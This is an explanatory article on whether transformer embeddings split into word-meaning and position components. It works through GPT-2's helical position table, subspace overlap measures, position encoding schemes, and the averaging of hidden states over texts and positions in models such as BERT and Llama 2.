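# Do transformer embeddings split into meaning and position?

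## How a transformer stores words and positions, and what a clean split would require

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Each vector is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to several thousand long. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it.

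Each of these vectors has to carry at least a word's meaning and its position. Without position, a model could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", since both contain the same words. A transformer stores meaning and position in the same list of numbers and reserves no entries for either. Two vectors may be close together because their words have similar meanings or because the words occupy neighbouring positions. Anyone who infers meaning from the vectors' geometry therefore has reason to ask whether they can be split into a meaning component and a position component.

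### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model stores a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's static embedding, and looks up the row for every token in the text. "Bank" gets the same row whether the text is about rivers or money.

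The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Each part computes a correction, which the model adds to the existing vector. The vector for a token at one place in a text, after a given layer, is called a hidden state or contextual embedding. By then, "bank" near "river" has a different vector from "bank" near "mortgage".

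In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. Layers can also avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions, as a flat sheet is a two-dimensional subspace of a room. In models with long vectors, Elhage and colleagues found that the static embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves room for a model to store position in a different subspace from words, though the architecture does not require this.

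Layer normalisation complicates the sum of word and position vectors. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer normalised the running sum itself after every addition; many later models normalise only the copy that enters each part of a layer. Suppose the word contributes (3, −3, 0, 0) and the position contributes (0, 0, 4, −4), and ignore the learned scale and shift. The word's first two entries normalise to 1.41 and −1.41 without the position, but to 0.85 and −0.85 with it. The word's contribution keeps its direction, but its size now depends on the position. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis because, "up to a variable scaling", neighbouring weights can absorb it, but that scaling makes words and positions harder to separate.

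To compute attention, the model multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing this by the square root of the number of entries in each vector gives the query-key score, which sets how much the first token attends to the second. The softmax function exponentiates each of a token's scores and divides by the total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors. An attention head performs this computation, and a layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each.

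### Why attention alone ignores word order

This calculation doesn't use position. If the query of "bites" in "dog bites man" scores 2 with "dog", 1 with "man" and 0 with itself, the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores depend only on the tokens, so they are the same in "man bites dog", as are the weights and the weighted average. Each word therefore ends up with the same vector in both sentences.

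Attention is permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs in the same way. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this with matrices. Let the rows of X be the token vectors and let P be a matrix that shuffles rows. Shuffling the input turns the queries Q, keys K and values V into PQ, PK and PV. The table of scores S becomes PSPᵀ, which has the same entries with the rows and columns shuffled. The softmax works row by row, so the table of weights A becomes PAPᵀ. Multiplying by the shuffled values gives PAPᵀPV, which equals PAV because PᵀP is the identity. This is the old output in the new order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument to a whole network by induction, showing that if the input of a layer has this property, its output does too.

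The argument assumes that every token attends to every other, but models that generate text apply a causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The mask keeps the model from using the word it is being trained to predict. With the mask, "bites" averages over "dog" and "bites" in one sentence and over "man" and "bites" in the other, so the two outputs differ. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. *Graphical einops* (2026) illustrates why: masking a sequence a, b, c is equivalent to giving the tokens separate inputs, [a] for the first, [a, b] for the second and [a, b, c] for the third.

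Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without position information and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. With a causal mask, the model without position information reached 13.10, against 13.05 for one with a learned vector for each position. But masked language models of the BERT type, which fill in missing words and attend in both directions, had a perplexity of 147.18 without position information and 4.06 with it.

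Haviv and colleagues conjecture that a causal model can in effect count the tokens before each position. For example, if the first token has a distinctive value vector and a head spreads its attention evenly, the output at position n contains 1/n of that vector. But the signal fades quickly. Positions 2 and 3 differ by a sixth of the vector, and positions 500 and 501 by only four millionths. This fits the researchers' finding that a small network trained to predict a token's position from its hidden state was more accurate near the start of the text. It also fits evidence that the mask is a poor substitute for explicit position information. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models on data in which position mattered at different places. Models with only a causal mask could learn a bias toward the beginning of the sequence but not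 the end, while models with explicit position information learned both.

### How models receive position

The original transformer adds a fixed vector for each position to the static embedding there. The vector's entries come from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Entry 2i at position pos is sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)), and entry 2i + 1 is the cosine of the same quantity, where d is the length of the vector. The fastest wave repeats about every 6 positions, and the slowest has a period approaching 63,000 positions. Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because shifting the position by any fixed amount is then a linear operation on the vector, which they expected to make relative distances easy to learn.

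"Attention Is All You Need" also reports "nearly identical" results with learned position embeddings, a second table with one trainable row for each place in the sequence. GPT-2 and BERT both use such a table, which makes them convenient to study because researchers can compare its rows directly with the rows for words. The drawback is that a table with 1,024 rows has no row for position 1,025.

Other methods change the query-key scores instead of the embeddings. T5, a Google model from 2019, adds a learned number to each score that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, with one shared number for all distances beyond a limit. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) proposed ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty proportional to distance. The penalty per token differs by head, ranging from 1/2 to 1/256 in a model with eight heads. At a distance of ten tokens,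 the head with the largest penalty subtracts 5 from the score, which cuts the weight before rescaling by more than 99%; the head with the smallest cuts it by about 4%. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, uses ALiBi.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding (RoPE), which also acts inside attention. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. When the model takes the dot product of a query at position 12 with a key at position 9, the two rotations partly cancel, and only the difference of three steps remains. The same two vectors at positions 112 and 109 give the same result. The score is xⱼᵀ Kᵀ R(i − j) Q xᵢ, where x is a hidden state, Q and K are here the query and key matrices, and R is the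 rotation. Position enters the score by multiplying the word vectors, so there is no separate position term to subtract.

Rotary encoding is now the de facto position scheme for language models, according to *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Qwen and Mistral among the models that use it. One explanation for its wide use, given in *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), is that it outperformed ALiBi in later comparisons. The remaining option is to use no position encoding and rely on the causal mask.

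GPT-2 and BERT include a position vector in the input, so their hidden states contain position information from the start. With T5's biases, ALiBi and rotary encoding, as Press and colleagues point out, no position information enters the value vectors, so a layer's output contains none explicitly. Position can still affect the output indirectly, through attention weights that depend on distance. Any position component in the hidden states of recent models that use these methods must therefore come from the layers' computation.

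### Five things that "decompose" can mean

The statement that embeddings decompose into meaning and position covers at least five separate claims:

1. The vector is a sum of one part that depends only on the word or text and another that depends only on the position.
2. The two parts lie in near-orthogonal subspaces, that is, at close to a right angle.
3. The position part has few dimensions.
4. An experimenter can change either part without disturbing what the model does with the other.
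5. Each part is interpretable: a person can say what its directions stand for.

Any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so a clean split also requires that one part depend only on the word and the other only on its position. Moving a word from position 1 to position 2 must then shift its vector by the same amount, whatever the word is. GPT-2's input meets this condition because it is made by adding a word vector and a position vector. Hidden states may not, so researchers estimate the two parts by averaging over many texts and positions, then check how much of the vector the averages leave unexplained.

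When a vector is the sum of a word part and a position part, the two parts need not be perpendicular for later layers to use them independently. For example, in a vector with two entries, the word might contribute w × (1, 0) and the position p × (1, 1). These directions are only 45 degrees apart, but a later layer can recover w exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, and p by taking the second entry alone.

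A model can also use word and position jointly when they are stored at right angles. Suppose the first axis holds the word's value, w, the second holds the position's value, p, and a neuron computes w + p − 1, with negative results set to zero. When w = 1, moving p from 0 to 1 switches the neuron on. When w = 0, the same change leaves it off. Layer normalisation has a similar effect, since a larger position part shrinks the word part even when the two are perpendicular.

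The number of dimensions position occupies doesn't determine whether it is separate from the words. A model could give each of 100 positions its own axis, all perpendicular to the words, and position would then fill 100 dimensions while staying separate from them. Or position could run along a single line that also distinguishes common words from rare ones, so it would use only one dimension but not be separate from the words at all.

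Interpretability is probably the hardest of the five to establish. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided hidden states into subspaces without using labels. One subspace was easy to interpret because its nearly parallel vectors came from tokens at very similar positions. Others were hard to interpret even though they were largely independent of the rest. Subtracting position from a vector also does not leave only meaning, because a static embedding plausibly carries a token's spelling, frequency and grammatical class as well.

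### The measures

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. It can mislead when all of a model's vectors share a common component, a tendency known as anisotropy, because any two of them then look alike. Subtracting the average vector first removes much of the problem. A few dimensions with unusually large values can also dominate the result, so some researchers rescale every dimension.

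Researchers use principal component analysis to count the dimensions that a set of vectors occupies. They stack the vectors as rows of a table, subtract the average row, and find the direction along which the rows vary most. They then repeatedly find the direction of greatest remaining variation that is perpendicular to those already found. Each of these directions, called principal components, has a singular value whose square is proportional to the variance along it. If the singular values are 6, 3 and 2, their squares are 36, 9 and 4, so the first component accounts for 73% of the variance. When a few components account for nearly all the variance, the data effectively occupy only those few dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests whether factors are orthogonal by counting dimensions this way and by directly measuring the overlap between subspaces. If one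 factor takes up 12 dimensions and another takes up 200, the two together should take up 212 if they are orthogonal, and a smaller total means that they share some dimensions.

A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to read a property, such as position, from hidden states. For categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For quantities, it is R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the total variance. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. A high R² can still leave large errors. Over 1,024 equally frequent positions, an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 93 places. The probe that Haviv and colleagues used was a small non-linear network, so its success showed that position was recoverable, but not that it lay along a straight direction. No probe can establish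 that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a component. The experimenter sets the component to zero or replaces it with its average while the model runs, then measures what changes, often the perplexity. If nothing changes, the model did not depend on the component in that test. A large change is harder to interpret, because removing the component may also produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

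### How orthogonal are random vectors?

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors are usually nearly orthogonal. Vaswani and colleagues note that if two vectors have d independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d. The dot product's typical size is therefore √d, and each vector's length is also about √d, so the cosine is typically √d / (√d × √d), or 1/√d. BERT's base version and the smallest GPT-2 both use vectors of 768 numbers, and 1/√768 is 0.036. Two random directions in such a space typically meet at an angle within about two degrees of 90, and some 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07. A cosine of 0.03 between a word vector and a position vector is therefore within the range expected by chance.

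A small overlap between subspaces can also arise by chance. In a 768-dimensional space, a random vector has no preferred direction, so each of 768 perpendicular axes holds on average 1/768 of its squared length, and any 12-dimensional subspace holds 12/768, or 1.6%. If position occupies 12 dimensions and the word vectors have 1.6% of their squared length there, the overlap is what we would expect by chance. Only an overlap clearly below 1.6% would be evidence that training has pushed the two apart.

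An overlap can be tiny and still be several times larger than chance. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) examined how language models represent a word's class and the individual word, which raises the same geometric question as meaning and position. The direction for word class carried almost none of the variation between individual words, yet the overlap was 3.9 to 13.0 times what a random subspace would give, and the multiple grew with the width of the model. In a space of 768 dimensions, a single direction holds 0.13% of the variation by chance, so 13 times chance would still be only 1.7%. That may be enough separation for reading off one property with little contamination from the other, but it is poor support for the idea that the model keeps them strictly apart.

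The baseline assumes that vectors spread evenly over all the dimensions, but real ones do not. If words and positions both varied within the same 50 dimensions, the typical chance cosine between them would be 1/√50, or 0.14, and a measured value of 0.03 would look much more like real separation. If they varied within different sets of 50 dimensions, that alone would explain the low cosine, and we would need to explain why the sets differ. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how the model's vectors vary, as well as how many numbers each one contains.

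## GPT-2's input tables of word vectors and position vectors

GPT-2 small builds its input from two tables. The token table has 50,257 rows and the position table has 1,024, and every row in both is a vector of 768 numbers. For "dog" at position 7, the model adds the row for "dog" to row 7 of the position table. The input is a plain sum, which leaves open whether the word and position vectors lie at right angles, how many dimensions the position vectors take up, and what the word vectors contain.

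### The helix in the position table

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied principal component analysis to the position table and found that three components account for about 90% of its variance. Plotted in those three dimensions, the rows trace a helix, with the first positions at one end and the last at the other. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia compared, some trained by OpenAI and some by Stanford, have a clear helix. The exception is OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL.

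The shape comes from how the table's 768 columns change with position. Some rise or fall almost in a straight line as the position increases. Others go up and down in waves that repeat about every 512 positions, each starting at a different point in the cycle. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, identified the same linear and wave-like patterns when they studied GPT-2's first attention layer. Two waves a quarter of a cycle apart trace a circle, and a steady rise stretches the circle into a helix. The helix takes three dimensions, two for the circle and one for the rise.

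On a helix, moving ten positions along takes the same rotation and the same shift from any starting point. Vaswani and colleagues wanted a similar property from their sine and cosine vectors, but nothing in GPT-2's design imposes it on the learned position vectors. A straight line would also have this property, and nobody has established why training produced a helix instead. One suggestion, from the discussion under Yedidia's post, is that a helix keeps the 1,024 position vectors well apart without making those at the ends very long.

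The lengths of the vectors fit this idea. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted them for three sizes of GPT-2 and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Kamoda and colleagues found that the variance of a row's entries, which closely tracks its squared length, is exceptionally high at the first position and very low at the last. They suggest that the first row's size helps the model use the first token as an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content. The last row is probably undertrained, because GPT-2 never had to predict a token after the 1,024th.

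Beyond the three main components, the singular values of the position table fall quickly, and about 30 directions capture nearly all of the table. For the token table with its average row subtracted, *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) found some 10 to 30 large singular values followed by a long, nearly flat run, so word vectors vary in hundreds of directions.

### The overlap between the tables

We can measure the overlap by treating the 30 leading directions of the position table as the position subspace. We then split the token table into 768 perpendicular directions, ranked from largest to smallest by the size of the token vectors along them. For each of these word directions, we compute the share of its squared length that lies inside the position subspace. A share of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to the position subspace, and a share of 1 means it lies entirely within it.

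By chance, a word direction would have 30/768, or 3.9%, of its squared length in the 30 main directions of position. The average over all 768 word directions is always 3.9%, whatever the model has learned, because together they fill the whole space. Only the distribution of the overlap among them is informative. In GPT-2, most of the overlap is with the lowest-ranked word directions, so the main directions of position are ones that the words barely use.

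A small part of the overlap falls on the strongest word directions, probably because the average word vector is far from zero. The strongest direction of the token table runs almost exactly along this average, which is large in many of the entries that position uses. This overlap should do little harm, because an offset common to all words does not help to tell them apart.

The separation is visible even in individual entries. The leading position directions are concentrated in about 40 of the 768 entries, where the word vectors vary less than they do elsewhere. GPT-2 adds the word and position vectors, but the result is close to concatenation.

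Training makes some subspaces overlap more. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measured the overlap between the 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's attention heads. The overlap in a randomly initialised model matched the chance value of 0.083 (64/768), but it averaged 0.188 in the trained model. The low overlap between words and positions is therefore unlikely to be a general side effect of training.

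Comparing individual pairs of vectors gives the same result. Gibson reports a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between any token vector and any position vector, and the token in that pair is a "glitch token", on which the model behaves erratically. The two tables form about 51 million pairs. Among that many independent random pairs in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.2. The fair comparison is somewhat lower because neighbouring position vectors resemble each other, but 0.15 is still no sign of overlap.

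Ablations show that the model can tolerate a complete separation at the input. Setting the position table to zero outside its 60 most active entries leaves the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, almost unchanged. Setting the token table to zero in the 30 or so entries most important for position even lowers the loss. This is surprising, since training should already have made such an easy improvement. A plausible explanation is that GPT-2 uses its token table both to look up the input and to turn the final hidden states into predictions. Values that help with prediction may add noise to the position signal at the input, and the ablation removed them only there.

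### What the word vectors contain

The geometry of the static embeddings only partly reflects meaning. In GPT-2's table, adding the difference between "houses" and "house" to "car" gives a vector closer to "cars" than to "car". But adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gives a vector still closer to "king" than to "queen".

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the token table of RoBERTa, a 2019 BERT-type model, into 200 clusters of similar vectors and inspected each one. They judged 67 to be clear groupings by meaning, such as clothing, body parts and time zones. Other clusters contained words with the same ending, the same part of speech or an initial capital. In a second test, they compared the clusters with people's ratings of words for properties such as pleasantness and concreteness. For 73 clusters, the ratings on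 at least one property were distributed in a way that random sets of words almost never produced. The researchers acknowledge that some of these clusters may instead reflect another property that correlates with the rated one.

Larger models show a similar mixture. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between static embeddings with human judgements of word pairs. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation was 0.56 for similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 for relatedness, as between "car" and "road". GloVe, a word-vector method from 2014, reached 0.59 and 0.50. A short distance in Pythia's table is therefore better evidence that two words are of the same kind than that they share a topic. Words of similar frequency also moved closer together throughout training,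 and most of the less common words kept traces of their random starting vectors.

Evidence also suggests that models use the meaning in these vectors. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied Google's Gemma 3 models using 301 words that people had rated on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel. For each scale, they averaged the differences between ten pairs of opposites to get a direction, then measured how far each word's vector pointed along it. These measurements correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers then changed the vectors and asked the model about the words. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. Such side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the two directions. Directions of meaning therefore overlap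 with each other even where the words as a whole are separate from position.

These patterns make up a modest part of the geometry. *Representational Capacity* (2026) examined dozens of models and found that training largely preserves the near-orthogonality of random token vectors, with pairs of related words in the tail of the distribution of angles. It notes that models such as GPT-2, which use one table for both input and output, have a different structure. A model may not need meaning in its token table at all. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes language models with fixed token vectors made from images of the characters. Those vectors cluster by token length, so any meaning such a model represents has to arise in later layers.

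### The position tables of BERT and RoBERTa

Some models learn a less orderly position table than GPT-2's. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, compared GPT-2's table with those of BERT and RoBERTa and with the fixed sine and cosine vectors, using 512 positions from each. They trained a linear regression to recover a position's number from its vector and tested it on held-out positions. In a second test, they used a linear classifier to predict which of two positions came first.

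| Position vectors | Average error, in positions | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sine and cosine | 0.0 | 5.08% |

The regression's error is below the average of 128 that always guessing the middle position would give, so BERT's table contains coarse information about absolute position. More flexible non-linear models did worse on the held-out positions, which suggests that the regression was not just too weak to recover position from BERT's table. BERT's table also spreads over many more dimensions than GPT-2's, with RoBERTa's in between. Whether a table has few dimensions therefore depends on the particular trained table and does not follow from adding position vectors to word vectors.

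Wang and Chen attribute the difference mainly to the training task. BERT and RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of the one they are predicting, so they may need only nearby words and rely less on exact positions than GPT-2 does. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data and settings, and some of those settings affect the tables. BERT's table has a break at position 128 because its developers trained it first on sequences of 128 tokens and later on sequences of 512. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with smaller batches, its table looked like BERT's without the break.

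Starting from a better position table only slightly improved the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained on six text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 78.0% with random vectors, 78.7% with BERT's, 78.9% with RoBERTa's and 79.7% with GPT-2's. The advantage of GPT-2's table over BERT's and RoBERTa's was larger on long sentences.

### Dividing the sum by a common scale

Even in GPT-2, the first attention layer receives a normalised copy of the sum of the word vector e and the position vector p. Kamoda and colleagues write this copy as (e + p)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries of e + p, and absorb the other steps of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights. Both vectors affect σ, so the sizes of e/σ and p/σ each depend on both vectors.

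The variance σ² equals Var(e) + Var(p) + 2Cov(e, p), where the variances and covariance are taken over the 768 entries. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average size of the covariance is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a word vector. The term 2Cov(e, p) is therefore typically about 4% of the word variance and changes σ by roughly 2% at most. Var(p) is also nearly constant over most positions, so σ depends mainly on the word. Gibson argues that this limits the entanglement because a word keeps almost the same scale wherever it appears. At the first position, however, the large position vector shrinks the word part.

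The position part varies more, because word vectors differ in size. Kamoda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its vector, so rare words tend to have larger vectors. Suppose the position variance is 1, a common word's variance is 1 and a rare word's is 3, with no covariance. Then σ is 1.41 for the common word and 2 for the rare one, so normalisation shrinks the same position vector to 71% of its size when it is added to the common word and 50% when it is added to the rare one. After normalisation, moving each word by one position shifts the two vectors by different amounts, so the input to attention is not strictly a word part plus a position part.

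However, both parts keep their directions, so a layer that projects the vector onto the position subspace can still recover the position up to a common factor, with little interference from the word.

### A transformer small enough to plot

The effect of attention on the two parts is easiest to see in a very small model. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer whose vectors have only two numbers each, so they could plot every vector exactly. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and it reads up to eight tokens at a time. After a plus sign, it has to produce the most recent even number, and by the end of training it almost always did.

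In the plot of the token table, the even numbers are spread out at the top, the odd numbers are bunched in the middle, and the plus sign is far from both. The eight position vectors form a ladder, in order from bottom to top. Adding each position vector to each token vector gives every token eight points, for a total of 96. The even numbers, odd numbers and plus signs still form visible clusters, and each token within them has its own small ladder of positions.

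The directions for word and position are not at right angles in this model. Even and odd numbers differ partly in height, and the ladder of positions also runs in that direction, so ignoring height to remove position would also discard information about the token. The clusters stay apart because the position vectors cover a smaller range than the token vectors. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so position can have its own directions, but this model can only separate the two by scale.

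Its attention head uses word and position together. The query of a plus sign scores higher with even numbers than with odd ones, and higher with later positions than with earlier ones, so in the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the last plus sign attends mainly to the 6. The head adds the value vector of that 6 to the plus sign's vector, which moves it into the region where the model predicts 6. The new vector depends on a token three places back, so it is no longer just the sum of "plus sign" and "position 7". Mahajne and Moldwin analysed a single model, which was trained on an artificial task and has no layer normalisation, so its layout may not recur elsewhere. But any attention layer adds information from other tokens in this way.

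GPT-2's first layer also passes on the position vectors themselves. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), each head in that layer multiplies the position vector by its own matrices and adds the result to the hidden state. This can put position information in directions outside the original helix, so deleting the input's position subspace from a later hidden state may not remove all the position information.

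## Averaging hidden states over texts and positions in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2

After the input layer, no table gives the word and position parts of a vector, so researchers have to estimate them from the hidden states. Song and Zhong (2023, revised 2024) did this in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* by averaging hidden states over many texts. They studied BERT, GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama 2, which were released between 2018 and 2023.

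### The four-part split

The method starts by running many texts of equal length through a model and collecting the hidden states from one layer. We can picture these in a grid, with a row for each text and a column for each position. Song and Zhong write the hidden state of text c at position t as

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

Here μ is the average of the whole grid. The position mean, pos(t), is the average of column t minus μ, and the context mean, ctx(c), is the average of row c minus μ. The interaction remainder, resid(c,t), is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the other three.

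Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance. An agronomist who plants several varieties of wheat in several fields can describe each plot's yield as the overall average, plus an amount for the variety, plus an amount for the field. If one variety does well only in wet fields, these three terms can't account for that effect, so it ends up in the remainder.

A grid of two texts and two positions shows how the split works:

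| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Text B | (3, −1) | (1, −1) |

The overall average is (2, 0). The position means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the context means are (0, 1) for text A and (0, −1) for text B. Adding the three parts gives every vector exactly, so the remainder is zero everywhere. For text A at position 1, for example, (2, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). Position and context lie on separate axes.

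Now change only the last vector, from (1, −1) to (1, 3):

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Text B | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |

The overall average and the average of each row become (2, 1), so both context means are zero. The position means are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1) for text A, and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for text B. The two texts still have different vectors, but their context means are now the same.

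In the second grid, suppose text A is "dog man" and text B is "man dog", and that "dog" contributes (0, 1) and "man" contributes (0, −1). Every vector is then exactly the overall average plus a position part plus a word part. The words and positions do not interact, yet the remainder is not zero. It is the word part, which is left over because neither the text nor the position alone determines the word.

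We could split a grid of random numbers into the same four parts, so only the size and behaviour of the parts in hidden states can be evidence of anything. In any such grid, the squared lengths of the position, context and remainder parts add up to the total squared distance from the overall average. In the first grid, this total is 8, with 4 from position and 4 from context. In the second, it is 12, with 8 from position, 4 from the remainder and none from context.

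This does not make the position and context means perpendicular. For example, if the vectors were single numbers, text A could have 2 and 0 at its two positions and text B could have 0 and −2. Position and context would then each account for half of the total variation, but both sets of means would lie on the same line. So a right angle between the two sets of means is a finding about the model.

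### The texts, and a check at the input

Song and Zhong used 6,400 samples of 512 tokens, or about 3.3 million hidden states per layer. Each position mean averages over 6,400 texts, so chance differences between texts largely cancel. If an entry has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, its mean has a standard deviation of 1/√6,400, or 0.0125. A context mean averages over 512 tokens, so the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.044 if the tokens are independent.

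They leave out the first token. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that in models with a causal mask, this token attends only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on its own static embedding. In the Llama and Mistral models studied in that paper, every text begins with the same start marker, so the first column of the grid would contain one vector repeated 6,400 times. The first token is usually also the attention sink, and such an unusual column could dominate the position means.

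Song and Zhong also exclude the final layer. There is independent evidence for treating it separately in BERT-type models. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) found that linear probes could recover position up to the second-to-last layer of these models but hardly at all in the last. It suggests that the models discard position at the end because filling in a missing word depends on meaning. However, Song and Zhong do not seem to have excluded the final layer consistently, since their average rank and relative norm for GPT-2 match the averages over all 13 sets of hidden states, from the input to the final layer.

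At the input, GPT-2's position means should equal the rows of its position table minus the table's average row, plus a little sampling noise. BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector, so their position means there should reflect only sampling noise and any tendency of particular words to occur at particular positions.

This makes the input of BLOOM and Llama 2 a useful control for the measurements in later layers.

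### The shape and size of the position means

In most layers, the position means form a smooth curve, often a spiral, similar to the helix in GPT-2's position table. Song and Zhong estimate that the curve occupies about 9 to 13 dimensions on average, depending on the model and the texts, whereas 511 position means could fill several hundred.

But the same method estimates 6 to 8 dimensions in the control, the input of BLOOM and Llama 2, where the models have no position information. An estimate of 9 or 10 in a later layer is not much higher, so it doesn't show that these models use nine or ten dimensions for position.

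Song and Zhong report a second measure for each layer, the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one. After the input, it is close to 1 in BLOOM and Llama 2, so a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in their position means. The two measures can differ widely because the stable rank gives weak directions little weight. For example, position means with singular values of 20, 2, 2 and 1 occupy four dimensions, but their stable rank is 1.02.

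A single dominant direction could arise because the first few positions differ greatly from all the others, so it does not show that a model represents positions as evenly spaced points along a line. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, found this pattern in the position means of Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, computed from 32,000 text samples. After the first layer, the earliest positions had distinct means, while the means of later positions were very similar to each other. Leaving out the first token, as Song and Zhong did, would remove only part of this effect.

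Song and Zhong measure the size of the position part with a relative norm. This is the largest singular value of the position means divided by the largest singular value of the hidden states after subtracting the overall average. It can differ greatly from the share of variance due to position, because it compares only the strongest direction in each set, and most of the variation in hidden states may lie in other directions. Suppose the position means have one singular value of 8 and the others are negligible, while the hidden states have one singular value of 10 and two hundred of 5. The relative norm is 0.8, but the share of variance is 8² / (10² + 200 × 5²), or 64/5,100, which is about 1.3%.

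Even a true share of variance would not measure how much the model depends on a component. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of several models to find a two-dimensional subspace that differs from the directions of greatest variance. Deleting it removed 82–96% of six models' ability to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A component can therefore be small and still essential, so measuring the size of the position means cannot replace an ablation.

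### Context means and topics

A text's context mean is the same for all its tokens, so it can hold only what those tokens have in common. Song and Zhong found that context means cluster by topic. Two texts on the same topic tend to have context means that point in more similar directions than those of texts on different topics.

This clustering is evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, but only at the level of the whole text. Some of it needs no processing by the model, because at the input a context mean is the average of the text's static embeddings plus the average position vector, which is the same for every text. Articles about football share words such as "goal" and "match", so their averages will be similar before the first layer has run. Clusters in the deeper layers would have to be clearer than those formed by the average static embeddings to show that these layers add something.

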